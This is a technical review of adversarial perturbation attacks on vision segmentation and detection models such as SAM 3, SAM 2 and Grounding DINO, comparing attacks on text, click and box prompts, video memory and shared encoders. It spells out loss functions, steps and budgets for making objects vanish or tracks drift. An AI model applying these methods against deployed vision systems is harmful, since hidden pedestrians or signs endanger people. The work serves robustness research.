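Text prompts gave attackers a second way to make an object disappear. When a user clicks on an object in the first SAM, an attacker has to corrupt its outline to hide it. SAM 3 scores every mask it finds for a phrase and discards those that score too low, so an attacker can hide an object by lowering its score, even if its outline is perfect. Two attacks from August and September 2026 exploit this, and each eliminates most of SAM 3's accuracy on phrases. But under attack, SAM 3 does about as badly with clicks in the one set of tests that includes them, and much of the damage seems to come from the image encoder, which processes the picture before SAM 3 uses the phrase.

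### Two scores and one threshold

SAM 3 considers 200 candidate objects for each phrase. It scores a candidate *i* for a phrase *t* with a product:

score(*i*, *t*) = p(*i* matches *t*, given that *t* is in the image) × p(*t* is in the image)

The second factor is the presence score, which all candidates share. Carion and colleagues separated it from the candidates' own scores because the two need different information. The whole scene helps in judging whether a school bus is present, while drawing its outline depends on local detail. They trained the candidates' own scores only on images that contain the named object, so those scores rank the regions and only the presence score measures whether the object is there.

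Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the best candidate's own score and the presence score are both 0.9 (invented numbers). Their product is 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the user gets a mask. If an attack lowers both scores to 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the user gets no mask, although a score of 0.7 would have passed the threshold on its own.

Multiplying the two scores makes the attacker's job easier if one change to the image lowers both. SAM 3 computes each score by passing a raw value through the sigmoid function. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a raw value of about 2.2, and 0.5 to a raw value of 0, so a model with a single score of 0.9 would miss the dog only after its raw value dropped by 2.2. With two scores of 0.9, a drop of 1.32 in each raw value, 40% less, is enough, because it brings both scores to about 0.71 and their product to 0.5.

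Carion and colleagues added the presence score to improve accuracy. Their main measure, cgF1, multiplies a measure of how well the masks fit when the named object is there by a measure of how well the model separates phrases that apply from phrases that don't. In a test, adding the presence score raised cgF1 from 50.7 to 52.2. Separation improved from 0.77 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect, but mask fit fell from 65.4 to 63.4. That fall is consistent with the presence score sometimes removing real objects even without an attacker.

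Clicks and boxes can bypass this step. When a user clicks on one object in a still image or draws a box around it, SAM 3 sets the presence score to 1 because the object is known to be there. When a box is instead an example of what to find, SAM 3 treats it like a phrase. The same box may therefore be easier or harder to attack depending on which way it is used.

### How Universal Concept Disruption works

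Wang and colleagues published Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) in August 2026. It is a white-box attack that trains one perturbation for all images and phrases, with a budget of 8/255. The quantity to minimise has four terms:

*L* = 0.5 × score + 0.15 × area + 0.5 × overlap − encoding

- The score term takes the ten highest final scores for a phrase, with the presence score already multiplied in, and penalises whatever exceeds a margin.
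- The area term is the average share of the image that the three highest-scoring masks cover, so it shrinks them.
- The overlap term compares those three masks with the best three from the clean image and penalises the closest match for each.
- The encoding term is the distance between the image encoder's output and its clean value, divided by the size of the clean output. The minus sign means that the attack increases it.

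The area and overlap terms ruin the masks of any candidates that stay above the threshold. The score, area and overlap terms depend on a phrase, and the attack averages them over up to four phrases that correctly name something in the picture. The encoding term uses no phrase and follows the same idea as Croce and Hein's attack on the first SAM.

Wang and colleagues trained the perturbation on only 100 images, half from LVIS and half from a dataset released with SAM 3. They made a single pass with two updates per image. They tested it on five datasets, drawing 100 images from each and repeating the draw three times. The table gives mask AP, averaged over several IoU thresholds as is usual on COCO.

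| Dataset | No attack | UCD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SA-Co Gold | 65.68 | 18.69 |
| LVIS | 64.00 | 30.51 |
| RefCOCO | 57.30 | 13.77 |
| PhraseCut | 34.34 | 9.44 |
| OpenImages | 75.85 | 21.23 |
| Average | 59.43 | 18.73 |

The attack did not have to be trained on a dataset to work on it. SAM 3's score fell by the smallest proportion on LVIS, although half the training images came from that dataset. Average cgF1 fell from 50.32 to 20.49 across SA-Co Gold and LVIS, the two datasets that also include phrases for objects absent from the image.

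The same perturbation worked on SAM 3.1, a later version, without further training. Average mask AP fell from 45.75 to 13.66, a 70% drop compared with 68% on SAM 3. The two models are closely related, since SAM 3.1 keeps the text input and the presence score, so this result doesn't show that the perturbation would work on an unrelated model.

### How much of the damage comes from the words?

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with parts changed or removed. All the tests in this table use text prompts, whatever the attacker trained on.

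| Version of the attack | Mask AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| Full attack (four phrases per image, 8/255) | 18.73 | 20.49 |
| Lower the presence score only | 57.34 | 45.03 |
| Lower the candidates' own scores only | 37.45 | 32.33 |
| Train on a 4 × 4 grid of clicks | 27.94 | 29.93 |
| Train on an 8 × 8 grid of clicks | 26.42 | 29.39 |
| Train on one phrase per image | 46.00 | 39.43 |
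| Train on two phrases per image | 37.15 | 31.16 |
| Train on three phrases per image | 24.91 | 29.72 |
| Four phrases per image, shuffled between images | 27.71 | 30.21 |
| Budget of 4/255 | 56.73 | 44.05 |
| Budget of 16/255 | 5.81 | 7.37 |

Attacking the presence score alone barely worked, which is surprising because that one number can in principle remove every mask. The loss may be part of the reason. The sigmoid function is almost flat near 1, so an attack that penalises the score itself has a very small gradient when the score is high. At 0.99, the gradient is about a ninth of what it is at 0.9. Attacking the raw value before the sigmoid would avoid this problem, so a different attack on the presence score might succeed.

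Training on phrases lowered SAM 3's mask AP under text prompts by about 8 points more than training on clicks did. This shows only that an attacker who expects phrases should train on phrases, not that text is SAM 3's weak point. A perturbation trained on an 8 × 8 grid of clicks still cut mask AP under text prompts from 59.43 to 26.42, about four-fifths of the drop caused by the full attack.

Shuffling the phrases had a similar effect. Most phrases no longer matched their images, but the attack still did 78% of its usual damage. Using one correct phrase per image worked much worse than using four shuffled ones. Varied prompts therefore seem to matter more than correct ones, probably because a perturbation fitted to one phrase works poorly on others. Each variant got the same number of updates, though an update with four phrases uses more computation than one with a single phrase.

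The effect of the encoding term is consistent with this. Removing it weakened the attack more than removing any other term, and it is the only one that involves no prompt. So is the comparison with older attacks. Wang and colleagues adapted GRAT, a 2024 attack designed to transfer from the first SAM to models built on it, and it left SAM 3 with a mask AP of 21.76, compared with 18.73 for UCD. An attacker could thus have done nearly as well without designing anything around the presence score.

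At 4/255, UCD reduced SAM 3's mask AP by less than 5%. At the same budget, Croce and Hein's universal perturbation reduced the first SAM's mIoU with click prompts by about two-thirds. These results can't be used to rank the models because the metrics and images differ, but they don't suggest that SAM 3 with text prompts is easier to attack. The 200 updates may also have been too few to train UCD for so small a budget.

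### Training against the hardest prompts

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published AdvPCS, another universal white-box attack, which trains on phrases, clicks and boxes together. It looks for the prompts that resist it most and works on those:

minimise over δ the maximum over prompts *p* of Σ *L*(*x* + δ, *p*), within the budget ε

In practice, each round goes as follows:

1. Collect several prompts of each type for the object. A language model such as GPT-5.4 supplies phrases with nearly the same meaning. The clicks fall to the left, in the centre and to the right of the object. The boxes are the tight one and copies enlarged by 15% and 30%.
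2. For each type, keep the prompt under which SAM 3 is most confident that the object is there.
3. Update the perturbation against the chosen phrase, click and box together.

The loss pushes the raw presence score and the candidates' raw scores towards −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. Because it uses a squared distance on the raw values, it pushes hardest where the model is most confident, and so avoids the flat part of the sigmoid. Boxes count five times as much as clicks or phrases in the candidates' part. Another term keeps the candidates' probabilities similar across the three prompt types, so that the perturbation doesn't specialise in one of them. (A further term targets SAM 3's memory in video.)

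Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 10/255 and trained for 15 passes over 1,500 video frames from SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3. They attacked SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate the SAM models. The table gives mIoU in per cent on still images, before and after the attack. The text column uses SA-Co, and the other two columns are averages over YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS.

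| Model | Text | Clicks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 87.5 → 0.1 | 73.8 → 0.4 | 87.6 → 5.4 |
| SAM 3.1 | 72.7 → 0.6 | 46.3 → 1.6 | 85.0 → 15.5 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 75.1 → 11.2 | 49.1 → 34.4 | 67.2 → 55.7 |
| Average of the three | 78.4 → 4.0 | 56.4 → 12.2 | 79.9 → 25.5 |

SAM 3 failed almost as completely with clicks (0.4%) as with phrases (0.1%). Text looks like the weakest type of prompt by a wide margin in the averages, but most of the gap between text and clicks in the bottom row comes from EfficientSAM3, which kept about 70% of its score under clicks and only 15% under text. Zhou and colleagues suggest that text is weaker because it relies more on high-level meaning.

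Even that gap may not be due to the prompts. The perturbation was trained on SA-Co frames, and SA-Co is the only dataset on which the researchers tested text. They tested clicks and boxes only on datasets not used to train the perturbation. The choice of datasets therefore put text at a disadvantage, and no one can tell from these figures how large it was.

Box prompts were the hardest to attack in all three models, as they had been in the first SAM, even though the attack gave them extra weight. Extra clicks also made the models a little harder to attack. In the video tests, average mIoU under attack was 7.45% with one click and 20.58% with four.

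It is also unclear which of SAM 3's two ways of handling clicks and boxes was attacked, because Zhou and colleagues describe the settings only as point, box and text modes. Their loss lowers the presence score under all three prompt types, but SAM 3 ignores that score when it outlines a single clicked object in a still image. Either this part of the loss had no effect on such prompts, or the researchers ran clicks and boxes through the part of SAM 3 that searches for every matching object. If they used the search, lowering the presence score could have hidden objects under clicks as well as under phrases, and the near-equal results would be less surprising.

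### Do older attacks work on SAM 3?

The two papers disagree about attacks designed for earlier models, most clearly about UAP-SAM2, which *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced for SAM 2. The AdvPCS paper shares six of its eight authors with *Vanish into Thin Air*.

UAP-SAM2 was designed because older attacks worked poorly on SAM 2. With a perturbation limit of 10/255, DarkSAM removed 98% of the first SAM's score on two video datasets, but only 22% of SAM 2's. UAP-SAM2 divides each picture into 256 regions and puts a random prompt in each, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a particular prompt. It pushes the model towards labelling the object's pixels as background, and moves the encoder's output away from that of the clean picture and towards those of unrelated pictures. A last loss term makes the encoder's outputs for consecutive video frames differ.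 On still images, UAP-SAM2 reduced the smallest version of SAM 2 to between 27.5% and 61.6% mIoU in six tests, while the unattacked model averages over 76%.

Each team adapted older attacks to produce one perturbation for all images, then ran them against SAM 3. The next table shows the results. "Lost" is the share of the clean score that the attack removed.

| Attack on SAM 3 | UCD paper: mask AP | Lost | AdvPCS paper: mIoU | Lost |
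|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | – | 81.65 | – |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 0% | 74.30 | 9% |
| Region attack by Shen and colleagues | 58.46 | 2% | 23.01 | 72% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 4% | 11.58 | 86% |
| The paper's own attack | 18.73 | 68% | 2.49 | 97% |

Both papers report that DarkSAM does little to SAM 3. The region attack and UAP-SAM2, however, are nearly harmless in one paper and destroy most of the masks in the other.

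The difference in perturbation budget, 8/255 versus 10/255, probably doesn't account for the gap between 4% and 86%. A small increase in budget could matter, since UCD went from nearly useless at 4/255 to very strong at 8/255. But UAP-SAM2 showed no such jump on SAM 2, where it already lowered mIoU by more than 33% on average at 4/255.

Training is a better explanation. Wang and colleagues gave every attack the same schedule as their own, 200 updates on 100 images. Zhou and colleagues also used one schedule for all, but theirs comes to about 22,500 updates, counting each frame as one. UAP-SAM2's effect on SAM 2 had levelled off only after ten passes through the training data, and in the UCD paper it got one. Training on unrelated photographs also weakened it, because the last term of its loss needs consecutive frames. A short schedule favours the method it was chosen for, even when every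 method gets the same one.

The choice of metric explains less. An attack can lower many scores without changing AP much, while mIoU drops to zero for any object whose mask disappears. But Wang and colleagues also reported cgF1, which counts only masks that score above 0.5, and UAP-SAM2 lowered it only from 50.32 to 46.20. The type of prompt doesn't explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues tested only phrases, but in the other paper UAP-SAM2 also worked with phrase prompts, reducing mIoU to 1.18% on SA-Co videos.

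Until someone runs UAP-SAM2 on the UCD test images with a full training schedule, the AdvPCS figures are the better guide to what older attacks can do to SAM 3, because they come from people who know the method and trained it for longer. The figures may still make AdvPCS look stronger than it is, since the same people chose the schedule. Neither paper tests the other's new attack.

If the AdvPCS figures are right, SAM 3 is easier to attack than SAM 2, and not only through text. Under the UAP-SAM2 attack, SAM 3 scored at most 26.4% mIoU in each of seven still-image tests, six of which used clicks or boxes. The small SAM 2 never scored that low under the same attack. The cause could be SAM 3's new image encoder, which was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Language may therefore have made the model more fragile through its training and not through users' text prompts. No one has tested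 this, and DarkSAM's results show the opposite trend, with each newer model losing less.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of text, click and box prompts would use the same objects for all three. SAM 3 segments every object that matches a phrase but only one object for a click, so each test image should contain a single object of the named kind. A tester would write a phrase, place a click and draw a box for that object, then compare all three masks with the same annotation. The images should come from a dataset that the attacker didn't train on.

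Some prompts fail even without an attack. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, SAM 3.1 scored only 42% to 54% on unaltered images when prompted with single clicks, perhaps because these are often ambiguous. The fairest count would include only objects that SAM 3 outlines correctly under all three prompts. Similarly, Liang and colleagues counted only people whom a detector still found behind a grey square.

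To compare prompt types fairly, the tester should train one perturbation on phrases, one on clicks, one on boxes and one on all three, using equal numbers of images and updates, and then try each against every type of prompt. Otherwise, a low score under text prompts could mean that text prompts are easier to attack or only that the perturbation was trained on them. Training should also continue until the damage stops growing, or the results will depend on the chosen training schedule.

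A tester could measure the effect of the presence score by fixing it at 1 and repeating the attack on phrase prompts. Carion and colleagues suggest this setting for counting tasks, where the user already knows that the object is there. The attacker would have to train a new perturbation for the altered model. If most objects were still detected, the presence score would be the weak point, and a user who knows what is in the picture could avoid much of the danger by fixing the score at 1. If most objects still disappeared, the attack would be damaging the candidates' scores or the image encoding. The test should also use each box in two ways, as a request to outline the object inside it and as an example of what to find.

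Finally, future tests should use smaller perturbation budgets. UCD and AdvPCS each apply one perturbation to all images, which needs a larger budget than the image-specific attack Croce and Hein ran on the first SAM at 1/255. Running that attack on SAM 2 and SAM 3 with clicks and boxes, and on SAM 3 with phrases, would separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of text prompts.

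## Does an attack last through a video?

Altering one frame at the start of a video can make SAM 2 lose an object for the next hundred frames, but altering one in the middle usually has little effect. This is because a user normally prompts the model once, on the first frame, and the model then tracks the object using its memory of earlier frames.

### What the models remember

After SAM 2 draws a mask of an object in a frame, a small network called the memory encoder combines the mask with the image encoder's output and stores the result. The model then compares the next frame with the stored memories and uses both to draw the new mask. Ravi and colleagues keep prompted frames and recent frames in separate queues, along with short vectors that summarise the object. In ordinary tracking, the memory keeps the first frame permanently, along with the six most recent ones, and each new frame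 replaces the oldest of the six, according to *A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2* (2024).

The model outlines frame 51 using the first frame and frames 45 to 50. If an attacker alters only frame 50, one of those seven frames is damaged, and it has left the memory by frame 57. If the attacker alters frames 50 to 55, all six recent frames in memory are damaged at frame 56, and only the first frame is clean. If the attacker alters the first frame, the damage stays in memory for the whole video. Errors can also persist after the altered frame leaves the memory, because the model stores its own outlines, including wrong ones.

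SAM 3 (Carion et al.) has a tracker of the same kind, and for phrase prompts it adds a detector that searches every frame for matching objects. It matches these detections to the tracked masks by overlap, starts a new track for any object left over, and periodically replaces the tracker's masks with confident detections. The detector therefore has another chance to find the object in a clean frame after an attack. SAM 3 also stores only frames in which it predicts with high confidence that the object is present. This should keep out frames where an attack made the model miss the object, but not frames where the model confidently outlined the wrong thing.

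### Breaking the link between frames

To find out why DarkSAM harms SAM 2 much less than the original SAM, Zhou and colleagues computed a DarkSAM perturbation on a video's first frame and added it to every frame. SAM 2 kept most of its accuracy even with a perturbation budget of 32/255, more than three times the usual limit. In their example, adding noise to a single middle frame also did little, but perturbing the earlier frames stored in SAM 2's memory visibly damaged the current frame's mask.

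This is the reason for UAP-SAM2's loss term for neighbouring frames. With φ for the image encoder and *x*ᵢ for frame *i*, the term pushes δ to

minimise Σᵢ cos(φ(*x*ᵢ₊₁ + δ), φ(*x*ᵢ + δ))

The memory encoder uses φ's output, so when neighbouring frames get dissimilar encodings, the memory of one is of little use for segmenting the next. Zhou and colleagues found that the current frame's similarity to both the previous frame and the first frame kept falling through the video.

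The UAP-SAM2 tests used 15 frames per video and a perturbation limit of 10/255, with a click on the first frame. Without an attack, SAM 2 averages more than 76% mIoU across YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE, three video datasets with annotated masks. UAP-SAM2 reduced the smallest SAM 2 model's average to 37.7%, compared with 49.0% for the best older attack, a general-purpose universal one, and 58.8% for DarkSAM. UAP-SAM2 therefore removed about half of the score, and the tracker often kept part of the object.

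The paper reports that the attack is consistently stronger on video than on still images, but its figures are mixed. With the universal perturbation, scores were lower on video in five of six averages, by at most five points, and almost ten points higher in the sixth. With a separate perturbation for each sample, scores were higher on video in five of six averages.

### Pulling the tracker onto a lookalike

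An attacker can also try to move the track to another object. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, November 2026) presents an attack that looks for such objects in SAM 2's own outputs. SAM 2 produces several candidate masks for each frame and keeps one. In ten unaltered videos, when the model was less confident, the candidates disagreed more and more attention went to regions outside the tracked object. The rejected masks thus point to regions that the track might move to.

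DistractAttack, a white-box attack, uses this as follows:

1. Run the tracker on the clean video and on the altered video side by side.
2. Collect possible distractors: regions whose features resemble the target's, regions covered by rejected masks, and regions that draw attention in the altered run.
3. Keep a list of up to ten distractors, merging near-duplicates, and give more weight to regions that match the list.
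4. Update the perturbation by projected gradient descent. The loss lowers the mask values on the target, raises them on the distractors, and makes the frame's features resemble the distractors more than the target.

Gebremedhin and colleagues tested two attack settings on SAM 2.1 Large, using 100-frame videos. In one, the attacker computes a single perturbation for each video and adds it to every frame, with a budget of 8/255. In the other, the attacker alters only the first frame, with a budget of 4/255.

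The first three scores below come from 104 tracking videos that started from a box. Overlap is the mean IoU over all frames, "wrong place" is the share of frames in which the tracker's output did not touch the visible object, and "nothing" is the share in which it returned no mask. The last column is J&F, the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy, in per cent, on 100 segmentation videos that started from a mask. VOSPGD is an older attack on the first frame.

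| Attack | Frames altered | Overlap | Wrong place (%) | Nothing (%) | J&F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.836 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 87.2 |
| UAP-SAM2 | all | 0.689 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 58.7 |
| DistractAttack | all | 0.420 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 51.0 |
| UAP-SAM2 | first | 0.245 | 1.4 | 50.5 | 33.4 |
| VOSPGD | first | 0.172 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 24.5 |
| DistractAttack | first | 0.076 | 9.3 | 65.7 | 19.6 |

Altering only the first frame, at half the budget, did far more harm than altering all 100 frames. The strongest first-frame attack used 20 later frames to find distractors, but did not alter them. An attacker who saw only the first frame still reduced the overlap to 0.131.

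The attack sends the tracker to the wrong place more often than rival attacks do, but the most common failure was an empty output. "Wrong place" includes any region away from the target, not only a similar object. Still, lookalikes seem to matter in some scenes. When every frame was altered, the tracker went to the wrong place in 18.4% of frames on underwater videos selected for their distractors, compared with 4.5% on GOT-10k, a general tracking dataset.

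To test whether the effect fades, the researchers computed perturbations on the first 100 frames of ten videos and applied them unchanged to longer stretches, up to frame 1,000. The overlap recovered by 28.7%, compared with 46.1% for UAP-SAM2.

### Separate aims for the first frame and the rest

A universal perturbation can be trained for the model's two jobs, though it can't be fitted to one video's distractors. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, also from November, point out that a tracker first stores the object the user indicated and then follows it from memory without further prompts. Earlier attacks either ignored the second job or used the same loss for both. They also targeted the mask, which can look empty while the graded values it is computed from still leave a trace of the object in memory.

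Their attack on SAM 3, called AUV, targets the first frame's memory directly. Let *E* be the memory that the altered frame leaves, *E*₀ the memory the clean frame would leave with an empty mask, *E*₁ the normal clean memory, and *n* the number of values in each. The first loss is

*L* = ‖*E* − *E*₀‖²/*n* + exp(−10 ‖*E* − *E*₁‖²/*n*)

The first term pulls the memory towards "no object here". The second equals 1 when the memory is unchanged and shrinks towards 0 as the memory moves away from its clean value. On later frames, a different loss reduces the variance, across the picture, of the features that the model has already combined with its memory, so that no region stands out as the object. Training starts with the first frame alone, then adds the others. Shen and colleagues used eight frames from each YouTube-VOS training video, with a budget of 10/255.

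They also measured when frames collapsed and how many did, considering only frames that SAM 3 tracked reasonably well without an attack. A frame counts as collapsed if the attack at least halved its score. Onset is the position of the first collapsed frame as a percentage of the frames considered, and coverage is the percentage of them that collapsed. The last two columns give coverage when the attack starts at frame 20.

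| Dataset and prompt | Onset: UAP-SAM2 | Onset: AUV | Coverage: UAP-SAM2 | Coverage: AUV | From frame 20: UAP-SAM2 | From frame 20: AUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS, mask | 52.5 | 5.5 | 35.9 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| DAVIS, click | 10.4 | 2.2 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| YouTube-VOS, mask | 50.9 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 85.1 | 47.4 | 84.6 |
| YouTube-VOS, box | 36.1 | 7.0 | 56.6 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 85.9 |

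In a video with 80 usable frames, an onset of 5.5% means that tracking collapses at about the fourth frame. Onset is set to 100% when no frame collapses, so the late average onsets for UAP-SAM2 may partly reflect videos in which the attack never succeeded. AUV's advantage is large when the user starts from a mask or box and small when the user starts from a click, where the older attack already worked well.

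On DAVIS with mask prompts, AUV lowered J&F from 92.2 to 8.4 at a perturbation budget of 10/255, to 12.3 at 8/255 and to 18.1 at 6/255, but only to 55.6 at 4/255. On MOSEv2, a harder version of MOSE, the score was lower at 4/255 (21.0) than at 10/255 (24.6), which suggests that differences of a few points on that dataset mean little.

Shen and colleagues then varied which frames the perturbation was trained on and which frames the attacker altered. These are J&F scores on DAVIS.

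| Trained on | First frame altered | Later frames altered | All frames altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame only | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later frames only | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

The first two perturbations each did more harm when the attacker left the first frame clean than when the attacker altered every frame. This is possibly because a pattern in every frame is also in the memory, so the stored object and the current frame still partly match, while altering only one of them would create a mismatch. This could also help explain why one altered frame harmed SAM 2.1 more than 100 did, but neither team tested the explanation.

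### When the later frames are clean

Wang and colleagues tested how much damage remains in a video after the attacker stops. They added their Universal Concept Disruption perturbation, trained only on still images, to the first frames of 15-frame clips, then measured mask AP on only the clean frames that followed. The user's phrase applied from the first frame, and the test covered 200 video-phrase pairs from 50 videos.

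| Altered frames | Clean frames scored | No attack | After the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 5.31 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 10.36 |

No scored frame contains a perturbation, so the error carries over from earlier frames, but the effect is modest. After 14 altered frames, SAM 3 lost 19% of its score on the next clean frame, compared with 68% when the same perturbation is in the scored image. The last row is based on a single frame per clip, and the test can't show how quickly SAM 3 would recover over a longer clean stretch.

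This looks inconsistent with AUV, which reduced SAM 3's J&F on DAVIS to 23.3 by altering only the first frame. The prompts may account for much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used phrases, so SAM 3's detector could search each clean frame again, while Shen and colleagues started from a mask, so the tracker had to rely on its memory. If so, text prompts help the defender. But AUV was also built to corrupt memory and had a larger budget, 10/255 compared with 8/255. Running AUV on the first frame alone with phrase prompts would separate the two explanations.

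### Phrases, clicks and boxes in video

When the attacker alters every frame, the repeated search no longer helps, because the perturbation is also present each time the detector runs. AdvPCS, by Zhou and colleagues, is the clearest example. For video, it adds a memory term that pushes the frame-to-frame changes in the stored features and the vectors that summarise the object away from the direction they take in the clean video.

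The table gives mIoU in per cent before and after the attack at 10/255. The phrase results come from SA-Co, and the click and box results are averages over YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS.

| Model | Phrase | Click | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68.5 → 0.0 | 74.7 → 7.5 | 83.9 → 35.3 |
| SAM 3.1 | 68.7 → 1.3 | 81.3 → 26.8 | 86.5 → 52.4 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 73.5 → 12.5 | 50.3 → 24.9 | 50.4 → 18.8 |

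Phrase prompts again did worst, though SA-Co is also the dataset the perturbation was trained on. With box prompts, SAM 3 kept 35.3% in video but only 5.4% on still images, even though it received a box only at the start of the video. Memory seems to have protected the object against this attack.

AUV casts doubt on how much protection a box prompt gives. With box prompts on DAVIS, it reduced SAM 3's J&F to 7.6, while AdvPCS left an mIoU of 41.1 on the same dataset at the same budget. The metrics differ, but both are near 89 without an attack, so the choice of metric alone cannot explain the gap. Shen and colleagues offer an explanation. They compared the memories that SAM 3 stores after a mask, a click and a box for the same object, and found cosine similarities of 0.98 or more. The features it uses to draw the mask were much less similar, at 0.61 to 0.86. An attack on the memory therefore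 depends little on how the user pointed to the object.

AUV also works when the prompt is a phrase, where it harms detection more than tracking. On one part of the SA-Co video benchmark, the score for finding the right objects fell from 44.7 to 1.2, while the score for keeping each object's identity from frame to frame fell from 83.2 to 64.3.

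## Do attacks built on one model work on others?

Most of the attacks described so far used the target's own weights. An attacker targeting a private model usually has to build the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. In the published tests, faint perturbations built on older detectors did little harm to Grounding DINO and GLIP. Attacks can transfer much better between models that share an image encoder. Many models share one because training a good encoder is expensive and several are free to download. The harm in these cases depends on how much the second model's makers retrained the encoder.

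### From older detectors to Grounding DINO

Nguyen and colleagues ran a broad test of transfer between detectors. They used EBAD, an attack that optimises one perturbation against several surrogates (models the attacker can inspect) at once, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. EBAD also queries another detector, here the closed-set RetinaNet, up to ten times to measure its progress. They report testing the altered versions of 5,000 COCO images on 26 detectors, but their results list only 23.

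The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that seven of these detectors lost. The pair of surrogates was Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the group of four added FCOS and SSD. The last two columns use the group of four and average over IoU thresholds stricter than the 0.5 used in the other columns.

| Detector | Random noise | Pair | Group of four | YOLOv3 and GLIP | Small objects | Large objects |
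|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 | 12.2 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| DETR | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 | 12.5 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 2.4 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| RTMDet-X | 3.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 19.2 | 7.2 |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 14.2 | 3.5 |

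Faster R-CNN lost 23% of its mAP to the attack built on four surrogates, while the two Grounding DINO models lost 6% and 9%. Random noise alone removed 2% to 3% of Grounding DINO's mAP. The gap is narrower relative to noise, since the attack did 4.4 times as much damage as noise to Faster R-CNN and 3.1 times as much to Grounding DINO Tiny. This Faster R-CNN was also easy to attack because one of the surrogates was the same detector with a smaller encoder.

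Scores fell by a larger percentage on small objects, those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels, in every row. Grounding DINO Base lost 14.2% of its score on them and 3.5% on objects larger than 96 × 96. Part of this difference may arise because detectors usually start with a lower score on small objects, so losing the same number of points is a larger percentage drop. The drop could still matter for driving, where distant pedestrians and traffic signs appear as small objects.

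Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer detectors resist attacks better because of their designs and larger training sets. The figures give no evidence that text protects Grounding DINO. RTMDet-X, a recent closed-set detector, lost 9.8%, and an old, small version of YOLOv3 lost 9.5%, both close to Grounding DINO Tiny's loss.

### Why a small loss does not prove robustness

EBAD is a weak attack even when it has the target's weights. It reduced the mAP of the smaller Faster R-CNN by 22.4%, while the untargeted TOG attack reduced it by 55.6% with the same perturbation budget and number of steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that EBAD's average change to a pixel value started at the limit of 10 levels and shrank to about 5 after several steps, leaving about half the budget unused. In a smaller test, they tried all 49 pairings of seven detectors on 500 images. A perturbation built on RetinaNet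 reduced DETR's mAP by 8.8%, and one built on DETR itself reduced it by 8.0%. Knowing the target's weights didn't help here, so the attack itself probably limits the damage.

The surrogates were also a poor match for Grounding DINO. All four in the strongest group are older convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters, whereas Grounding DINO and GLIP use transformers. Replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP in the pair raised Grounding DINO Tiny's loss from 5.8% to 8.0%, so more similar models seem to make better surrogates. A group of four modern detectors might be considerably more effective, but the survey didn't include one.

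The test also used only COCO's 80 class names, and every detector had trained on COCO. A rarer name may get a lower score to begin with, so a smaller drop would be enough to make the detector miss the object.

These small losses are compatible with the result of Liang and colleagues, whose patches hid people from Grounding DINO Tiny in 64% of test photographs. Liang and colleagues built visible patches using the model's weights and a long optimisation, whereas EBAD had ten steps, a faint perturbation and no access to Grounding DINO.

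The measures also differ. The patches often lowered a person's score below the usual threshold of 0.3 but not close to zero. Because mAP has no fixed threshold, a transferred perturbation could hide many people in this way and barely change mAP.

Both studies therefore found Grounding DINO easy to fool when the attacker has its weights, but how hard it is to fool without them remains unclear. Testing patches built on one detector against another would help to answer this. Liang and colleagues made a separate patch for each of their six detectors, so testing each patch on the other five would need no further optimisation.

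### Attacks on a shared image encoder

An attacker doesn't need the target's full weights if they have one of its parts. Suppose a company builds a model *g*(φ(*x*)) by adding its own components *g* to a public image encoder φ. The attacker can find a perturbation δ that pushes φ(*x* + δ) away from φ(*x*) without knowing *g*. Croce and Hein attacked SAM's encoder this way so that the attack wouldn't depend on the prompt. If several companies build on the same φ, one altered image may fool all their models.

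Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, tried this with an image encoder from CLIP. The encoder returns one vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector for the whole. The attack changes the patch vectors:

minimise cos(φ(*x* + δ), φ(*x*)) over δ, within the budget ε

The attack uses no labels or text. Mei and colleagues tested it on ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to score candidate boxes and find the one object that a phrase describes, a task called visual grounding. On the validation images of RefCOCO, a standard grounding dataset, the attack reduced accuracy from 48.2% to 27.1% with a perturbation budget of only 2/255 and 100 steps. ReCLIP uses the public CLIP encoder without retraining it, so the attacker had the exact weights of the part under attack.

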